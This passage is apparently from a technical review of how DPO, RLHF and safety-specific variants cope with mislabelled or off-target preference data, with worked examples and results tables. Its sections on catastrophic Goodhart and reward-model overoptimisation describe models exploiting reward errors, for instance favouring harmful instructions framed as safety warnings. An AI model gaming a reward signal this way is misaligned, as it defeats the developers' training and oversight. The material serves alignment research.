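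Fujisawa and colleagues first tested the method on film reviews. They had GPT-2 large write four continuations of each opening, and used a sentiment classifier as the true reward to build 10,000 clean training pairs. They then flipped 10% to 40% of the labels. Hölder-DPO earned a higher average reward than the other methods at every flip rate and lost only a little as the rate rose. The estimates of ε were accurate up to 20% and then began to saturate. At a true rate of 40%, they depended heavily on γ:

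| γ | Estimated ε (true value 40%) | Flagged pairs that were flipped | Flipped pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 64% | 40% |
| 2 | 24% | 93% | 55% |
| 4 | 31% | 89% | 69% |
| 6 | 41% | 83% | 86% |
| 8 | 44% | 79% | 86% |

The last column follows from the two before it. At the default γ of 2, the method missed nearly half the flipped pairs, and removing everything it flagged would have reduced contamination only from 40% to about 24%. A γ of 6 would have worked much better, but a developer who doesn't know ε has no way to know that. The estimates are more useful for ranking datasets by how noisy they are.

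On a curated version of HH-RLHF with random flips, both the estimates and the detection of flipped pairs were nearly perfect. This test was probably too easy, because the curators had replaced low-quality responses with text from GPT-4, and in many pairs the writing style alone may have revealed which response was originally chosen. A third test used multilingual conversations with 40% flips and an 8-billion-parameter Ministral model. Hölder-DPO won 63% of comparisons, compared with 61% for Dr. DPO, 58% for DPO and 57% for robust DPO. The gaps were similar with a 12-billion-parameter model.

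Fujisawa and colleagues estimated ε at about 25% for the original HH-RLHF data, without added flips. They note that this agrees with earlier reports of label noise in the dataset. The agreement is weak support, because their estimates on film reviews saturated in this range. With the same γ, data that was 40% flipped gave a similar estimate. Toss-ups could also have inflated the 25% estimate. The judge-based audit by Song and colleagues found only 15% of randomly chosen pairs faulty.

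### Correct pairs that look like errors

Any loss that discounts surprising labels treats a hard but correct pair like a flipped one. Gao, Li and colleagues' study of difficult examples ranked pairs by their loss under a model trained on other pairs, and it provides evidence both for and against discounting surprising labels.

Models of different sizes, trained on different samples, learned the test pairs in much the same order, so difficulty appears to be a lasting property of a pair. Dropping the pairs with the highest losses before DPO raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by 9–16%. Presenting easy pairs first made little difference when the hard ones were left out, and changing the learning rate did not prevent the damage from the hard pairs. These results favour discounting, because a redescending loss suppresses largely the same pairs that Gao, Li and colleagues removed, and a model can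 perform better without them even if their labels are right.

But flipping the labels on the hardest pairs did not help, and larger models could learn from more of these pairs. A developer who copies a strong discount from a small model to a large one may discard distinctions the large model could have learned.

Gao, Li and colleagues measured general helpfulness, where losing some hard pairs may do little harm. Safety data is different because an important rule may appear in only a few pairs. In data like Dolci, where many pairs reward compliance with dangerous requests disguised as fiction, a handful of correct refusals would contradict what the model had learned from the rest. With Hölder-DPO at γ = 2, it would take more than 400 refusal pairs at g = −4 to match the weight of one pair at g = 0.7, where the weight peaks. DPO would give each refusal pair three times the weight of the pair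 at 0.7, which lets it learn from rare correct labels but also makes it vulnerable to flipped ones.

The pairs that Hölder-DPO removed from HH-RLHF show that this is a practical concern. Fujisawa and colleagues print two examples, in which users ask how to take cocaine and where to hide a camera or tracker among someone's belongings. In each pair, neither response refuses, and the annotator rejected the more helpful one. They call these labels flipped because a helpfulness objective should favor the more informative response. Under a safety objective, however, the annotators were right, and removing the pairs deletes on-target data. The pairs are poor training examples either way, since their chosen responses aren't refusals.

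After the removal, win rates rose for every method tested. DPO on the cleaned data beat Hölder-DPO on the original data. But a judge scored the responses on overall quality, and the paper reports no separate measure of safety, so win rates could have risen even if the models refused fewer harmful requests.

A developer can instead give surprising pairs more weight. Standard worst-case training does this by minimising the loss under the least favourable reweighting of the data, which amounts to reversing the sign of β′ in Dr. DPO's formula. With β′ = −1, a pair at g = −4 counts 55 times as much as a pair at g = 4, before applying DPO's own weights. This would protect rare refusals, but a few mislabelled pairs could then dominate training, as Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts*.

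Their solution multiplies each pair's loss by a score for how closely its responses resemble the target data, so a surprising pair counts heavily only if it also looks on-target. The score comes from a classifier, so the method might handle off-target data from a consistent second source. In their experiments on HH-RLHF, though, they trained the classifier to separate chosen responses from rejected ones, so it learned the expressed objective, including whatever was off-target in it. The method raised DPO's win rate from 72.9% to 75.4% for a Llama model and from 74.8% to 75.4% for a Mistral model, though the Mistral gain is well within the variation between runs.

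### Off-target pairs that look correct

Discounting also fails in the opposite case, when off-target pairs don't conflict with what the model has learned. All the margins start at zero, so a redescending loss at first gives wrong pairs as much weight as right ones. Which pairs it later discounts depends on what the model learns first, usually the pattern that most of the data supports. Fujisawa and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats the majority as the true target and the minority as noise, which they consider reasonable for removing toxicity but not for matters of opinion.

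If off-target labels follow a simple rule, the model can learn it, and the margins of those pairs become positive. The pairs then lose weight like any others the model has learned, and their probabilities are too high for the ε estimator to flag them. The GPT-4o pairs in Wang, Chen and colleagues' experiment are an extreme case because DPO fitted them within a few steps. A redescending loss would soon have had no surprising pairs left to discount, even though the models DPO trained on these pairs were among the least safe.

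Where off-target labels form a local majority, a symmetric loss can do worse than DPO. Suppose 60% of the labels for one kind of borderline request are off-target and always go against the safer response, while the remaining 40% favour it. DPO learns a margin of 0.4 in the wrong direction, which may be too small to change the model's behaviour. The sigmoid loss, or Hölder-DPO at γ = 2, pushes the margin in the wrong direction without limit and increasingly discounts the correct 40%. If the local off-target share were below one half, the same losses would strengthen the right preference, so their result depends more sharply on ε than DPO's does.

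Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels*, show that giving different weights to the labels for and against a response shifts DPO's best margin by the logarithm of the ratio between the weights. To fully correct the earlier example, where flips reduced 90% agreement to 66%, labels for response a would need 4.6 times the weight of labels for response b. The right ratio depends on the clean preference for each comparison, which the developer doesn't know, so a fixed rule based on the margin can only approximate it.

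They train a small network to set the weights instead. To avoid needing clean labels, they translate each prompt into Chinese and back, then adjust the network so that the model's preference stays the same for the reworded prompt. This improved results on summarisation and dialogue, mostly at medium and high rates of randomly flipped labels. A random error is unlikely to survive rewording, because nothing in the text supports it. A learned rule such as "agree with the user" would survive easily, so the consistency test would not lead the network to reduce the weight of the pairs that taught it.

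## Does training through a reward model tolerate more than DPO?

A reward model doesn't protect against wrong labels by itself, because it learns from the same pairs as DPO with the same logistic loss. Its advantages are that it can represent preferences the language model's own probabilities can't, and can score responses missing from the dataset. In the most direct comparison on safety data, reinforcement learning against a reward model produced a far safer model than plain DPO, but DPO caught up on safety once the researchers changed its training pairs. Scoring new responses is also risky, because reinforcement learning steers the language model towards responses the reward model overrates.

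### Missing the target with correct labels

Gopalan and colleagues, whose three-response example showed that DPO can go wrong even with correct labels, also worked out what it does in general when a model can't represent every set of response probabilities. Each setting of the model's parameters implies a reward for every response, β · log(π / π_ref), and most reward functions match no setting at all. Given unlimited data with correct labels, DPO finds the implied rewards r that minimise

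Σ n(a, b) · KL(p*(a, b) ‖ p_r(a, b)).

Here n(a, b) is the number of comparisons between responses a and b, p* is the true probability that a label favours a, and p_r is the probability that r predicts. Geometrically, DPO projects the true rewards onto the set of rewards the model can express. If the true rewards lie in that set, every term can reach zero and the counts don't matter. Otherwise, the model has to get some comparisons wrong, and the counts determine which.

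In the three-response example, where the true rewards are 2, 3 and 1, the model gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1. It starts at θ = 0, where all three are equally likely and the average reward is 2.00. No value of θ makes both of the first two responses more likely than the third.

The implied reward gap between responses 1 and 3 is βθ, and the true gap is 1. If nearly all the comparisons are between these two, DPO sets βθ close to 1, so θ is about 0.1 when β is 10. The three probabilities become 36.7%, 30.1% and 33.2%. The best response is now the least likely, and the average reward has fallen to 1.97.

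| Training, with β = 10 | θ | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.00 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons between responses 1 and 3 | 0.10 | 1.97 |
| DPO, equal numbers of all three comparisons | −0.04 | 2.01 |
| RLHF with the true rewards | −0.05 | 2.02 |

When the other two comparisons are equally common, DPO moves in the wrong direction once comparisons of responses 1 and 3 make up more than about 65% of the data. A developer could therefore harm the model by collecting more labels of one kind, even if all of them were correct.

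The differences in the table are small because a β of 10 keeps the model close to the reference model. The paper's general theory covers only large values of β, but this example can be solved for any value. With a β of 0.1 and the same lopsided data, DPO would give response 1 almost every time, for an average reward of about 2, while RLHF would give the best response almost every time, for an average of about 3.

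RLHF does better here because it separates two steps that DPO combines. First, the reward model can learn three separate rewards, no matter how unevenly annotators compared the responses. RL then sets the language model's one parameter to its best value. Staying at the reference model is always an option and incurs no KL penalty, so the average reward can't end up lower than it started.

That guarantee holds only if the reward model is accurate. Suppose the reward model, like the language model, could learn only rewards of the form u, −u and 0. It would learn 1, −1 and 0 from the lopsided data, and RLHF would then settle at θ = 0.1, as DPO did. RLHF's advantage in the example therefore comes entirely from the reward model being more flexible than the language model. Real reward models often start as copies of the SFT model, and Gopalan and colleagues don't measure how much more flexible they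 are.

### Offsets for what the model cannot express

To keep DPO's single stage of training but avoid the projection problem, the same paper proposes AuxDPO. This method gives every response in the training data an adjustable offset, δ. With g as the margin before multiplication by β, the loss on a pair is

−log σ(β · g + δ(chosen) − δ(rejected)).

Without restriction, the offsets could explain every label and the language model would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore allows only offsets that would leave the RLHF solution unchanged if added to the true rewards. In the example, responses 1 and 2 must have equal offsets. An offset of 1.5 for both, with none for response 3, accounts for everything that θ can't express. θ then only has to fit the gap between responses 1 and 2, and it settles at −0.05, as in RLHF. The proportions of the comparisons no longer matter, as long as the comparisons connect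 all three responses. For large models, a penalty enforces the restriction approximately, one batch at a time.

Gopalan and colleagues trained three models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and tested how often they gave the chosen responses in RewardBench 2 higher probabilities than the rejected ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy rose by 14% relative to the starting model with DPO and by 32% with AuxDPO. For the smallest model, Qwen3 0.6B, it fell by 8% with DPO and rose by 18% with AuxDPO. AuxDPO's advantage was smaller when the models were trained on one part of RewardBench 2 and tested on another. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, Llama 3.1 8B scored 25% before training on UltraFeedback, 27% after DPO and 39% after AuxDPO.

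These gains are large, but none of the experiments included RLHF, so they don't show that a reward model would have done as well. UltraFeedback's labels also contain errors, and the offsets may have helped partly by absorbing them. The paper reports no separate results for safety.

### When do DPO and RLHF agree?

A different argument concerns the reference model. Let d be the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The RLHF solution then satisfies

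d = d_ref + Δr / β,

where Δr is the true reward gap. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that DPO and RLHF have the same objective only if this d is positive for every pair, which requires d_ref > −Δr / β. They measured how often the condition fails for Llama 3 8B Instruct on a version of UltraFeedback, with β at 0.1, and found that 45.5% of the pairs violated it.

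If a reference model is 1,000 times as likely to give a harmful answer as a refusal, d_ref is −6.9. With a Δr of 0.5 and a β of 0.1, RLHF adds 5, which brings the value to −1.9. The refusal is now much more likely than before, but the harmful answer is still nearly seven times as likely as the refusal. The paper calls DPO's behaviour on such pairs a failure because the loss can fall while the model still favours the rejected response.

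This doesn't show that RLHF is more tolerant, because RLHF's own solution favours the rejected response on these pairs. It also doesn't establish that the two methods have different solutions. Yang and colleagues contrast RLHF's finite reward gap with a DPO margin that grows without limit, but the DPO margin does so only when all the labels for a pair agree, and a reward model trained on the same labels would also learn an ever larger gap. If the labels follow Bradley–Terry, a sufficiently flexible model trained with DPO stops at the same −1.9 as RLHF. Yang and colleagues accept in an appendix that DPO's algebra works whether or not the condition holds.

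The 45.5% figure is also a weaker measure of the reference model's quality than it appears. Δr / β averaged 0.20, while d_ref had a standard deviation of 46.7, so the reward gap rarely affected whether a pair met the condition. In tests with other reference models, the share of pairs that violated the condition was within 0.3 percentage points of the share where the reference model already favoured the rejected response. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which makes long responses much less likely than short ones. Many pairs may therefore fail the condition simply because the chosen response is longer.

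The condition is still useful in practice because it gives developers a reason not to treat a falling loss as evidence of safe behaviour. Yang and colleagues also tested DPO with a deliberately bad reference model. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to imitate the rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, then ran DPO on the remaining pairs with their original labels. The resulting models won 15–17% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 after a correction for length. Models trained with a variant of DPO that requires a larger margin won 24–28%. The experiment did not include RLHF, and the same judge did not score DPO from an undamaged reference model, so the results don't show how much the bad reference model reduced DPO's win rate or whether a reward model would have helped.

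### A claimed advantage with wrong labels

*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026) claims that RLHF has a clear advantage over DPO when preferences depart from Bradley–Terry. It claims that DPO's loss of reward is at least proportional to γ, the largest departure in any preference probability, while RLHF's is at most proportional to γ². With γ at 0.1 and similar constants, RLHF's loss would be at most about a tenth of DPO's.

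The proof depends on the assumption that one of the functions the reward model could learn has an error of order γ². It doesn't show that training would find this function. The argument for DPO's larger error is that DPO fits the distorted preferences, but a reward model trained on the same preferences with the same loss fits them too. Guo reports simulations in which RLHF did better than DPO when the reward model was large enough, with an average reward of 0.87 compared with 0.82 at γ = 0.1, but the theorem doesn't explain that result.

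Developers should expect bad labels to affect both methods in much the same way unless they have a good reason to think otherwise. Opposed labels reverse a preference at the same shares in a reward model as in DPO, and the robust variants of DPO have direct counterparts for training reward models. Any difference in tolerance must come from what happens after the reward model is trained.

### PPO and DPO on the same safety data

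*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) compared DPO with RLHF on SafeRLHF, a dataset of more than 30,000 comparisons. The reinforcement-learning stage of RLHF used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm. The models are now old, with the main experiments using Llama 2 7B, but the study is unusual in measuring safety under several versions of the training data.

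SafeRLHF has separate labels for helpfulness and safety, and marks each response as safe or unsafe. Xu and colleagues combined these into one preference per pair. They chose the more helpful response if both were safe and the safer one otherwise, so some pairs were off-target for safety by design. The dataset's official evaluation models scored the trained models' responses. In the table, helpfulness is relative to Beaver, a model the dataset's developers had released.

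| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on general instructions | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO from that model | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after further SFT on safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe responses | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe responses | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO, first round | 86.7% | −3.22 |
| Iterative DPO, second round | 99.7% | −3.27 |
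| PPO from the general SFT model | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| PPO after further SFT on safe responses | 99.6% | 4.47 |

PPO beat plain DPO by 44 percentage points on safety when both started from the same model. Against DPO with the best starting model and filtered data, its lead was less than four points. How much the choice of method seems to matter therefore depends heavily on which version of DPO is compared with PPO.

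One filter dropped pairs in which both responses were unsafe, which improved both safety and helpfulness. The label in such a pair may be correct, but the chosen response is still unsafe. The other filter dropped pairs in which both responses were safe and helpfulness had decided the label. This raised the safety rate by another 15 points but lowered helpfulness by more than five points. Although these pairs were off-target for safety, they fit the goal of Xu and colleagues, who wanted an assistant that was helpful whenever it could be helpful safely.

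Iterative DPO has the current model write new responses, uses a learned reward model to label them, trains with DPO on the resulting pairs, and repeats with the new model as the reference. After two rounds, it was as safe as PPO. This suggests that the safety advantage comes mostly from scoring the model's own responses, and little from reinforcement learning itself. Wang, Chen and colleagues' results support this, since DPO was safest in their experiments when a reward model picked the best and worst of the model's own responses. But PPO remained much more helpful than iterative DPO, so the choice of algorithm may still affect how much helpfulness a model loses in becoming safer.

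The evaluation models came from the project that released SafeRLHF, so they may make the same mistakes as a reward model trained on the same data, which would favour PPO and iterative DPO. PPO also needed careful tuning. An SFT model solved 38.6% of introductory programming problems, but only 18.0% after training with a basic version of PPO. When Xu and colleagues normalised the learning signal, used larger batches and let the reference model change slowly during training, PPO reached 44.4%. A team without time to make these adjustments might do better with DPO.

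### What DPO does with responses it never sees

Xu and colleagues explain DPO's weakness by the responses that the dataset leaves out. In their simplest example, the reference model gives each of two responses half the time and a third response never. The dataset contains only comparisons that favour the first over the second. With a and b as the new model's probabilities for those two, DPO's loss is

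log(1 + (b / a)^β).

The loss reaches its minimum of zero when b is zero, regardless of the third response's probability. A model that gives the first response 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time therefore minimizes the loss. PPO can't produce this model, because the KL penalty is infinite for any response that the reference model never gives.

Real language models don't give responses a probability of exactly zero, and DPO starts from the reference model, so this only proves what the loss permits. A small experiment with eight prompts and eight possible responses showed a milder version of the effect in training. DPO raised the probability of one response missing from the data from 0.11 to 0.23, although nothing in the data supported the change. The reward model also overrated some missing responses. But PPO generates responses as it trains, so the KL penalty also applied to the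 missing responses and kept the model from shifting toward them.

The same study includes a case in which label errors can't explain DPO's poor result. Xu and colleagues paired correct programs with incorrect ones for a set of competitive programming problems and trained a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model on the pairs. They measured the share of problems the model solved when it could write 1,000 programs for each and submit ten. The SFT model solved 15.2%, PPO raised this to 22.4%, and DPO lowered it to zero. After one pass through the data, the DPO model was writing many meaningless fragments. Iterative DPO solved 3.2%. PPO received its reward directly from test cases in this experiment, so the result shows the value of scoring new responses accurately, but not how well PPO would work with a flawed reward model.

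### Six ways to fine-tune on harmless data

If DPO weakens safety by letting the model drift on text outside the dataset, objectives that limit this drift should preserve safety better. *Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) compares six objectives on harmless tasks such as school mathematics and legal questions. Four are SFT, DPO, SFT with a KL penalty, and odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), which adds a preference term to the SFT loss. The other two change the prompts. Conditional fine-tuning marks examples as safe or unsafe, and inoculation prompting explicitly requests bad behaviour in some training prompts so that the model doesn't learn to behave badly without being asked. The paper then reports how often five kinds of jailbreak succeeded.

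With little training, the objectives hardly differed. As training on the mathematics problems continued, Llama 3.1 8B became more vulnerable to jailbreaks under all of them, fastest under SFT and DPO. After 800,000 tokens, jailbreaks succeeded 8.7% of the time with ORPO and 9.3% with inoculation prompting, but the ORPO model solved only 60.0% of the problems, compared with 73.5% for inoculation prompting. Heavy training with SFT or DPO also made the model agree more often with statements typical of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. ORPO and the KL penalty had no clear effect on this.

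The evidence for anchoring the model is weaker than these results suggest. Averaged over all amounts of training on mathematics, jailbreaks succeeded 6.8% of the time with ORPO, 8.5% with SFT, 9.1% with DPO and 11.5% with the KL penalty, the highest rate of the six methods. On the three other tasks, all the averages fell between 10.8% and 12.4%, with overlapping margins of error. Vennemeyer and colleagues' printed formula for DPO omits the reference model, and their formula for the KL penalty has a sign that would reward moving away from the reference model. If the code matches the formulas, the experiment didn't test the usual version of either method. No arm used a reward model, so the study can't show whether RLHF would have preserved safety better.

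### Optimisation finds the reward model's errors

The strongest reason to doubt RLHF's tolerance of off-target data is that reinforcement learning searches for responses with high scores, and a response can score highly either because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. A reward model can be accurate on nearly all its training data and still produce a language model with high regret, meaning that its true reward is far below that of the best achievable model.

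Suppose the reward model judges every response correctly except for one type, harmful instructions presented as a safety warning. The reference model writes these 0.1% of the time. If the developers draw test pairs from the reference model, only about 0.2% of the pairs contain such a response, so the reward model's accuracy is at least 99.8%. Suppose also that it scores these responses 5 points above all others, which have equal scores. Training under the penalised objective then multiplies their odds by exp(5 / β). With β at 0.5, the factor is about 22,000 and their share rises from 0.1% to 96%, while with β at 2, the factor is about 12 and their share rises only to 1.2%.

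Low average error on the reward model's training data doesn't guarantee low regret, because responses that were rare before training count little towards that average, and training can make them common. A stronger KL penalty limits the damage, but it also limits how far training can correct the reference model's unsafe behaviour.

DPO does not fully avoid this problem. A DPO model with the same implied rewards would give responses the same probabilities, since the same formula links rewards to probabilities in both methods. But DPO does not search for high-reward responses. It changes the probability of an unseen response only as a side effect of training on other responses, whereas PPO samples the overrated response, scores it and reinforces it directly. This makes PPO's failures more systematic, though developers can also inspect the sampled responses during training and correct the reward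 model.

### When the KL penalty cannot help

In the last example, a larger β was enough to contain the error, but Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that for some errors no KL penalty guarantees a good result. They write the learned reward as U = V + X, where V is the response's true value and X is the reward model's error. The outcome depends on how quickly large errors become rare. An error has a light tail if the chance that it exceeds t eventually falls at least exponentially as t grows, and a heavy tail if that chance falls more slowly than any exponential.

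To see why the tail matters, consider a model that behaves like the reference model except that, 0.1% of the time, it gives a response with an error above 10,000. This adds at least 10 points to the average reward. If the reference model gives such responses with probability q, the KL divergence is roughly

0.001 · log(0.001 / q).

Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1 / t², a heavy tail. Then q is one in 100 million, and the KL divergence is only about 0.01. The model could get the same gain from larger and rarer errors with even less divergence, which approaches zero as the errors grow. If the chance is instead e^−t, a light tail, q is so small that the divergence is about 10, and it stays near 10 however large the errors are.

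Kwa and colleagues call the heavy-tailed case catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The average learned reward can grow without limit while the model's KL divergence from the reference model stays close to zero. If true value has a light tail, it can hardly improve at such a small divergence. In safety training, the model would earn an excellent average score by occasionally writing something bizarre that the reward model scores extremely highly, and it would otherwise be no safer than before. Kwa and colleagues prove a similar result for selecting responses whose reward exceeds a high threshold, so the problem isn't specific to the KL penalty.

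The theorem shows that such models exist, not that PPO would find them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and KL divergence would more likely both grow during training, which could still improve true value. A bounded reward rules out errors of unlimited size, but they warn that bounding the average reward can create another problem. Once the average is close to its maximum, the model gains more by reducing the KL divergence than by improving its responses.

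They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Each model scored 30,000 random token strings, and the larger one also scored 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model. The scores looked light-tailed, apart from an ambiguous result for the larger model on random strings. A direct search for inputs that the larger model overrated found none worth exploiting. Using the best one 1% of the time would have raised average reward by about 0.02, with a KL divergence of about 13. The scores include true value as well as error, so they are indirect evidence about the errors, and reward models trained in other ways may behave differently.

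Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty eventually raises true value as high as one likes. But they acknowledge that real errors don't seem to be independent, and off-target data tends to produce errors that are not. If annotators reward compliance in a safety dataset, the reward model overrates responses because they are unsafe. In the extreme case where the error equals −1.5 times the true value, the error's tail is as light as that of the true value, yet every increase in learned reward lowers the true value.

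If a reward model overrates some responses, generating new responses doesn't correct the error when the same reward model labels them. Iterative DPO is as exposed to this error as PPO, because each round marks the overrated responses as chosen and makes them more common in the next. To correct the error, the developer needs new labels for the trained model's current responses, from a source that doesn't share the error.

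## Which changes to data or objective keep training on target?

Labeling safety separately has the strongest evidence of any repair so far. Researchers used such labels to reverse every pair in which an unsafe response was preferred to a safe one, then trained a model on the result with DPO. The model gave no harmful responses on a standard test, but it also refused more harmless requests. Adding or rearranging data has had less consistent results. Teaching a model the reasons behind its target has worked well at Anthropic, but mostly in SFT and on a problem not caused by wrong labels.

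All of these repairs change what the model is trained to do. Robust losses, by contrast, leave the dataset unchanged, while relabelling by feature analysis and the filtering and swaps in OLMo 2 correct a known defect.

### One label for helpfulness, another for safety

When the more helpful response in a pair isn't the safer one, a single label can record only one of these facts. PKU-SafeRLHF avoids this by labeling helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and it also marks whether each response is safe. Most experiments on separate labels use a smaller version of the dataset, with about 27,000 pairs for training and 3,000 for testing.

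Safe RLHF, a method from 2023, trains a different model on each kind of label. As Kim, Jang and colleagues (2025) explain in *SafeDPO*, a reward model learns from the helpfulness preferences, and a cost model learns from the harmlessness preferences and the safety verdicts. An unsafe response has a cost above zero. Reinforcement learning then maximises

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), subject to average cost ≤ a chosen limit.

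The algorithm subtracts λ times the cost from the reward. It raises λ while the average cost is over the limit and lowers it otherwise. The weight on safety therefore adjusts to the model's behaviour, whereas in a pooled dataset it depends on how many labels of each kind the developers collected.

However, the constraint applies only to the average cost. Suppose safe responses have a cost of −1, unsafe ones have a cost of 4, and the limit is zero. A model that gives unsafe responses 20% of the time still meets the limit exactly. Safe RLHF also takes more resources than ordinary RLHF because it adds a cost model.

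### Swapping pairs with an unsafe winner

SafeDPO needs neither a reward model nor a cost model. *SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the later conference version of the work, starts from a stricter target, under which the model never gives an unsafe response. Its new reward equals the helpfulness reward r for a safe response and minus infinity for an unsafe one. The best model under the penalised objective then has the same form as in DPO's derivation for safe responses and gives unsafe responses zero probability.

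Nobody can observe this reward directly, but Bradley–Terry determines what labels based on it would look like:

- If both responses are safe, the helpfulness label stands.
- If only one response is safe, the reward gap is infinite, so the safe response always wins.
- If both are unsafe, the gap is undefined, and the ideal model would give neither response.

A developer can therefore produce the right labels by editing the existing ones. SafeDPO keeps a pair if the chosen response is safe, swaps the labels if only the rejected response is safe, and drops the pair if both are unsafe. It then runs ordinary DPO on the edited data. The proof assumes that the reference model gives a safe response to every prompt with at least some minimum probability, which is reasonable because a refusal is nearly always possible. But no real model reaches zero unsafe responses, partly because, as Xu and colleagues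 showed, DPO's loss places no limit on responses missing from the data.

The method also has an optional safety margin, Δ, for pairs with one safe and one unsafe response. With g as the margin before multiplication by β, the loss on such a pair is

−log σ(β · g − Δ).

With Δ at 10, the pair keeps nearly its full weight until β · g approaches 10. Without Δ, its weight falls to 0.02 when β · g reaches 4. Δ doesn't change the optimum, because the safe response always wins these pairs and their ideal margin is already infinite. In tests, safety was high at every Δ from 0 to 20, and a Δ of 50 reduced helpfulness.

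Kim and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model and tested it on XSTest's 200 unsafe and 250 safe prompts. SACPO, one of the methods they compared with SafeDPO, trains for helpfulness and then for safety.

| Training | Harmless responses to unsafe prompts | Refusals of safe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness labels | 14.5% | 0% |
| The same, without pairs whose chosen response is unsafe | 26.5% | 0.4% |
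| DPO on harmlessness labels | 81.5% | 4.0% |
| Safe RLHF | 84.5% | 3.2% |
| SACPO | 86.0% | 2.4% |
| SafeDPO | 100% | 12.4% |

This is direct evidence about off-target data, because a helpfulness label is off-target whenever it favours an unsafe response over a safe one. Removing such pairs helped only a little. The remaining labels still rated helpfulness, so the objective they expressed hadn't changed. Swapping the labels instead teaches the model to prioritise safety when it conflicts with helpfulness. Swapping also worked better than removal in OLMo 2.

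SafeDPO, which had a perfect score, gave 28 fewer harmful responses than SACPO to the 200 unsafe prompts, but it refused 25 more of the 250 safe ones. SafeDPO could be the worse choice for a chatbot whose users ask many harmless questions that sound dangerous.

Human judges found hardly any difference between SafeDPO and Safe RLHF. Five annotators rated responses to 100 questions from the PKU-SafeRLHF test data. SafeDPO scored 0.94 for safety and 0.50 for helpfulness, Safe RLHF scored 0.93 and 0.50, and the SFT model scored 0.43 and 0.87. GPT-4 had rated SafeDPO the most helpful method, but Kim and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 rates responses as more helpful because they are safer. The main reason to prefer SafeDPO to Safe RLHF is therefore that it's much simpler.

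The relabelling rule doesn't guarantee a particular level of safety either. Xu and colleagues had used the same rule in the version of their data without pairs of two unsafe responses, and the model trained on that version gave safe responses 80.8% of the time. Kim and colleagues report about 97% on a similar test. The two studies used different starting models and settings, and neither shows which difference mattered.

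### A finite penalty

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, short for Bregman Safety Optimization, start from a finite penalty, C, which they subtract from the reward of each unsafe response. The best model then satisfies

β · g = log-odds that annotators find the chosen response more helpful − C · (s_chosen − s_rejected),

where s is 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one. Suppose the chosen response is unsafe, the rejected one is safe, and the log-odds are 2. With C at 5, β · g should be −3, so the model should shift towards the safe response despite the helpfulness label.

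Nguyen and colleagues derive a family of losses that reach this solution, one of which has the same formula as SafeDPO's, including the margin. But a large C made training unstable, so they first swap and drop pairs as SafeDPO does. After that step, the safe response is preferred in every mixed pair and the ideal margin is infinite again. The finite solution no longer applies, and C affects only the strength of the training updates.

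BSO's charts show it scoring higher than SafeDPO, Safe RLHF and SACPO on both safety and helpfulness, on models of 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. The advantage depended on careful tuning. In tests on the smaller model, safety fell when C reached 40, and both scores dropped sharply when the setting for extra weight on safety pairs rose from 0.2 to 0.6.

### When the safety labels are wrong

Safe RLHF, SafeDPO and BSO all depend on correct safety labels, but random errors should do limited damage. If 5% of the labels were wrong at random, then among pairs where an unsafe response beat a safe one on helpfulness, SafeDPO would make the safe response the chosen one in about 90%, leave the unsafe response as chosen in 5%, and drop the remaining 5%. Correct pairs would therefore far outnumber wrong ones.

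Consistent errors are more serious. For example, an explanation of profane words is unsafe under the PKU-SafeRLHF guidelines. SafeDPO would therefore always rank a refusal above such an explanation, however many annotators found the explanation more helpful. In a pooled dataset, the helpfulness labels would at least have weakened the effect of this error.

BSO could amplify such errors further. Its default loss gives each pair the weight

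(R^1.2 + R^−0.2) / 4, where R = exp(C − β · g) for a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one.

At the main setting of C = 30, such a pair starts with more than 10¹⁵ times the weight of a pair whose responses are both safe. Training caps the size of each step, but if the code follows the printed formula, these pairs would dominate any batch that contains them until β · g nears 30. A redescending loss does the opposite. A false "unsafe" label would have the same effect on the weight as a correct one, and Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their method inherits errors in the labels.

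A developer also has to get a safety label for each response in a pair. This takes little work compared with collecting a second set of preferences, but datasets such as HH-RLHF and the LMArena votes don't include these labels.

### Training on one objective after another

Developers often add preference data to a model that has already had safety training, so they need to know whether the effects of that training last. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO on two objectives in sequence, in both orders, using four datasets. They scored each model by the share of test pairs for which it favoured the chosen response more strongly than the original model did, so 50% means no change.

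| Dataset | Objective | Trained first | After training on the other objective | Trained last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness | 67.0% | 61.4% | 59.7% |
| HH-RLHF | Helpfulness | 66.1% | 55.4% | 57.8% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness | 95.6% | 95.9% | 95.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness | 67.3% | 57.4% | 58.7% |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity | 86.1% | 80.1% | 83.9% |
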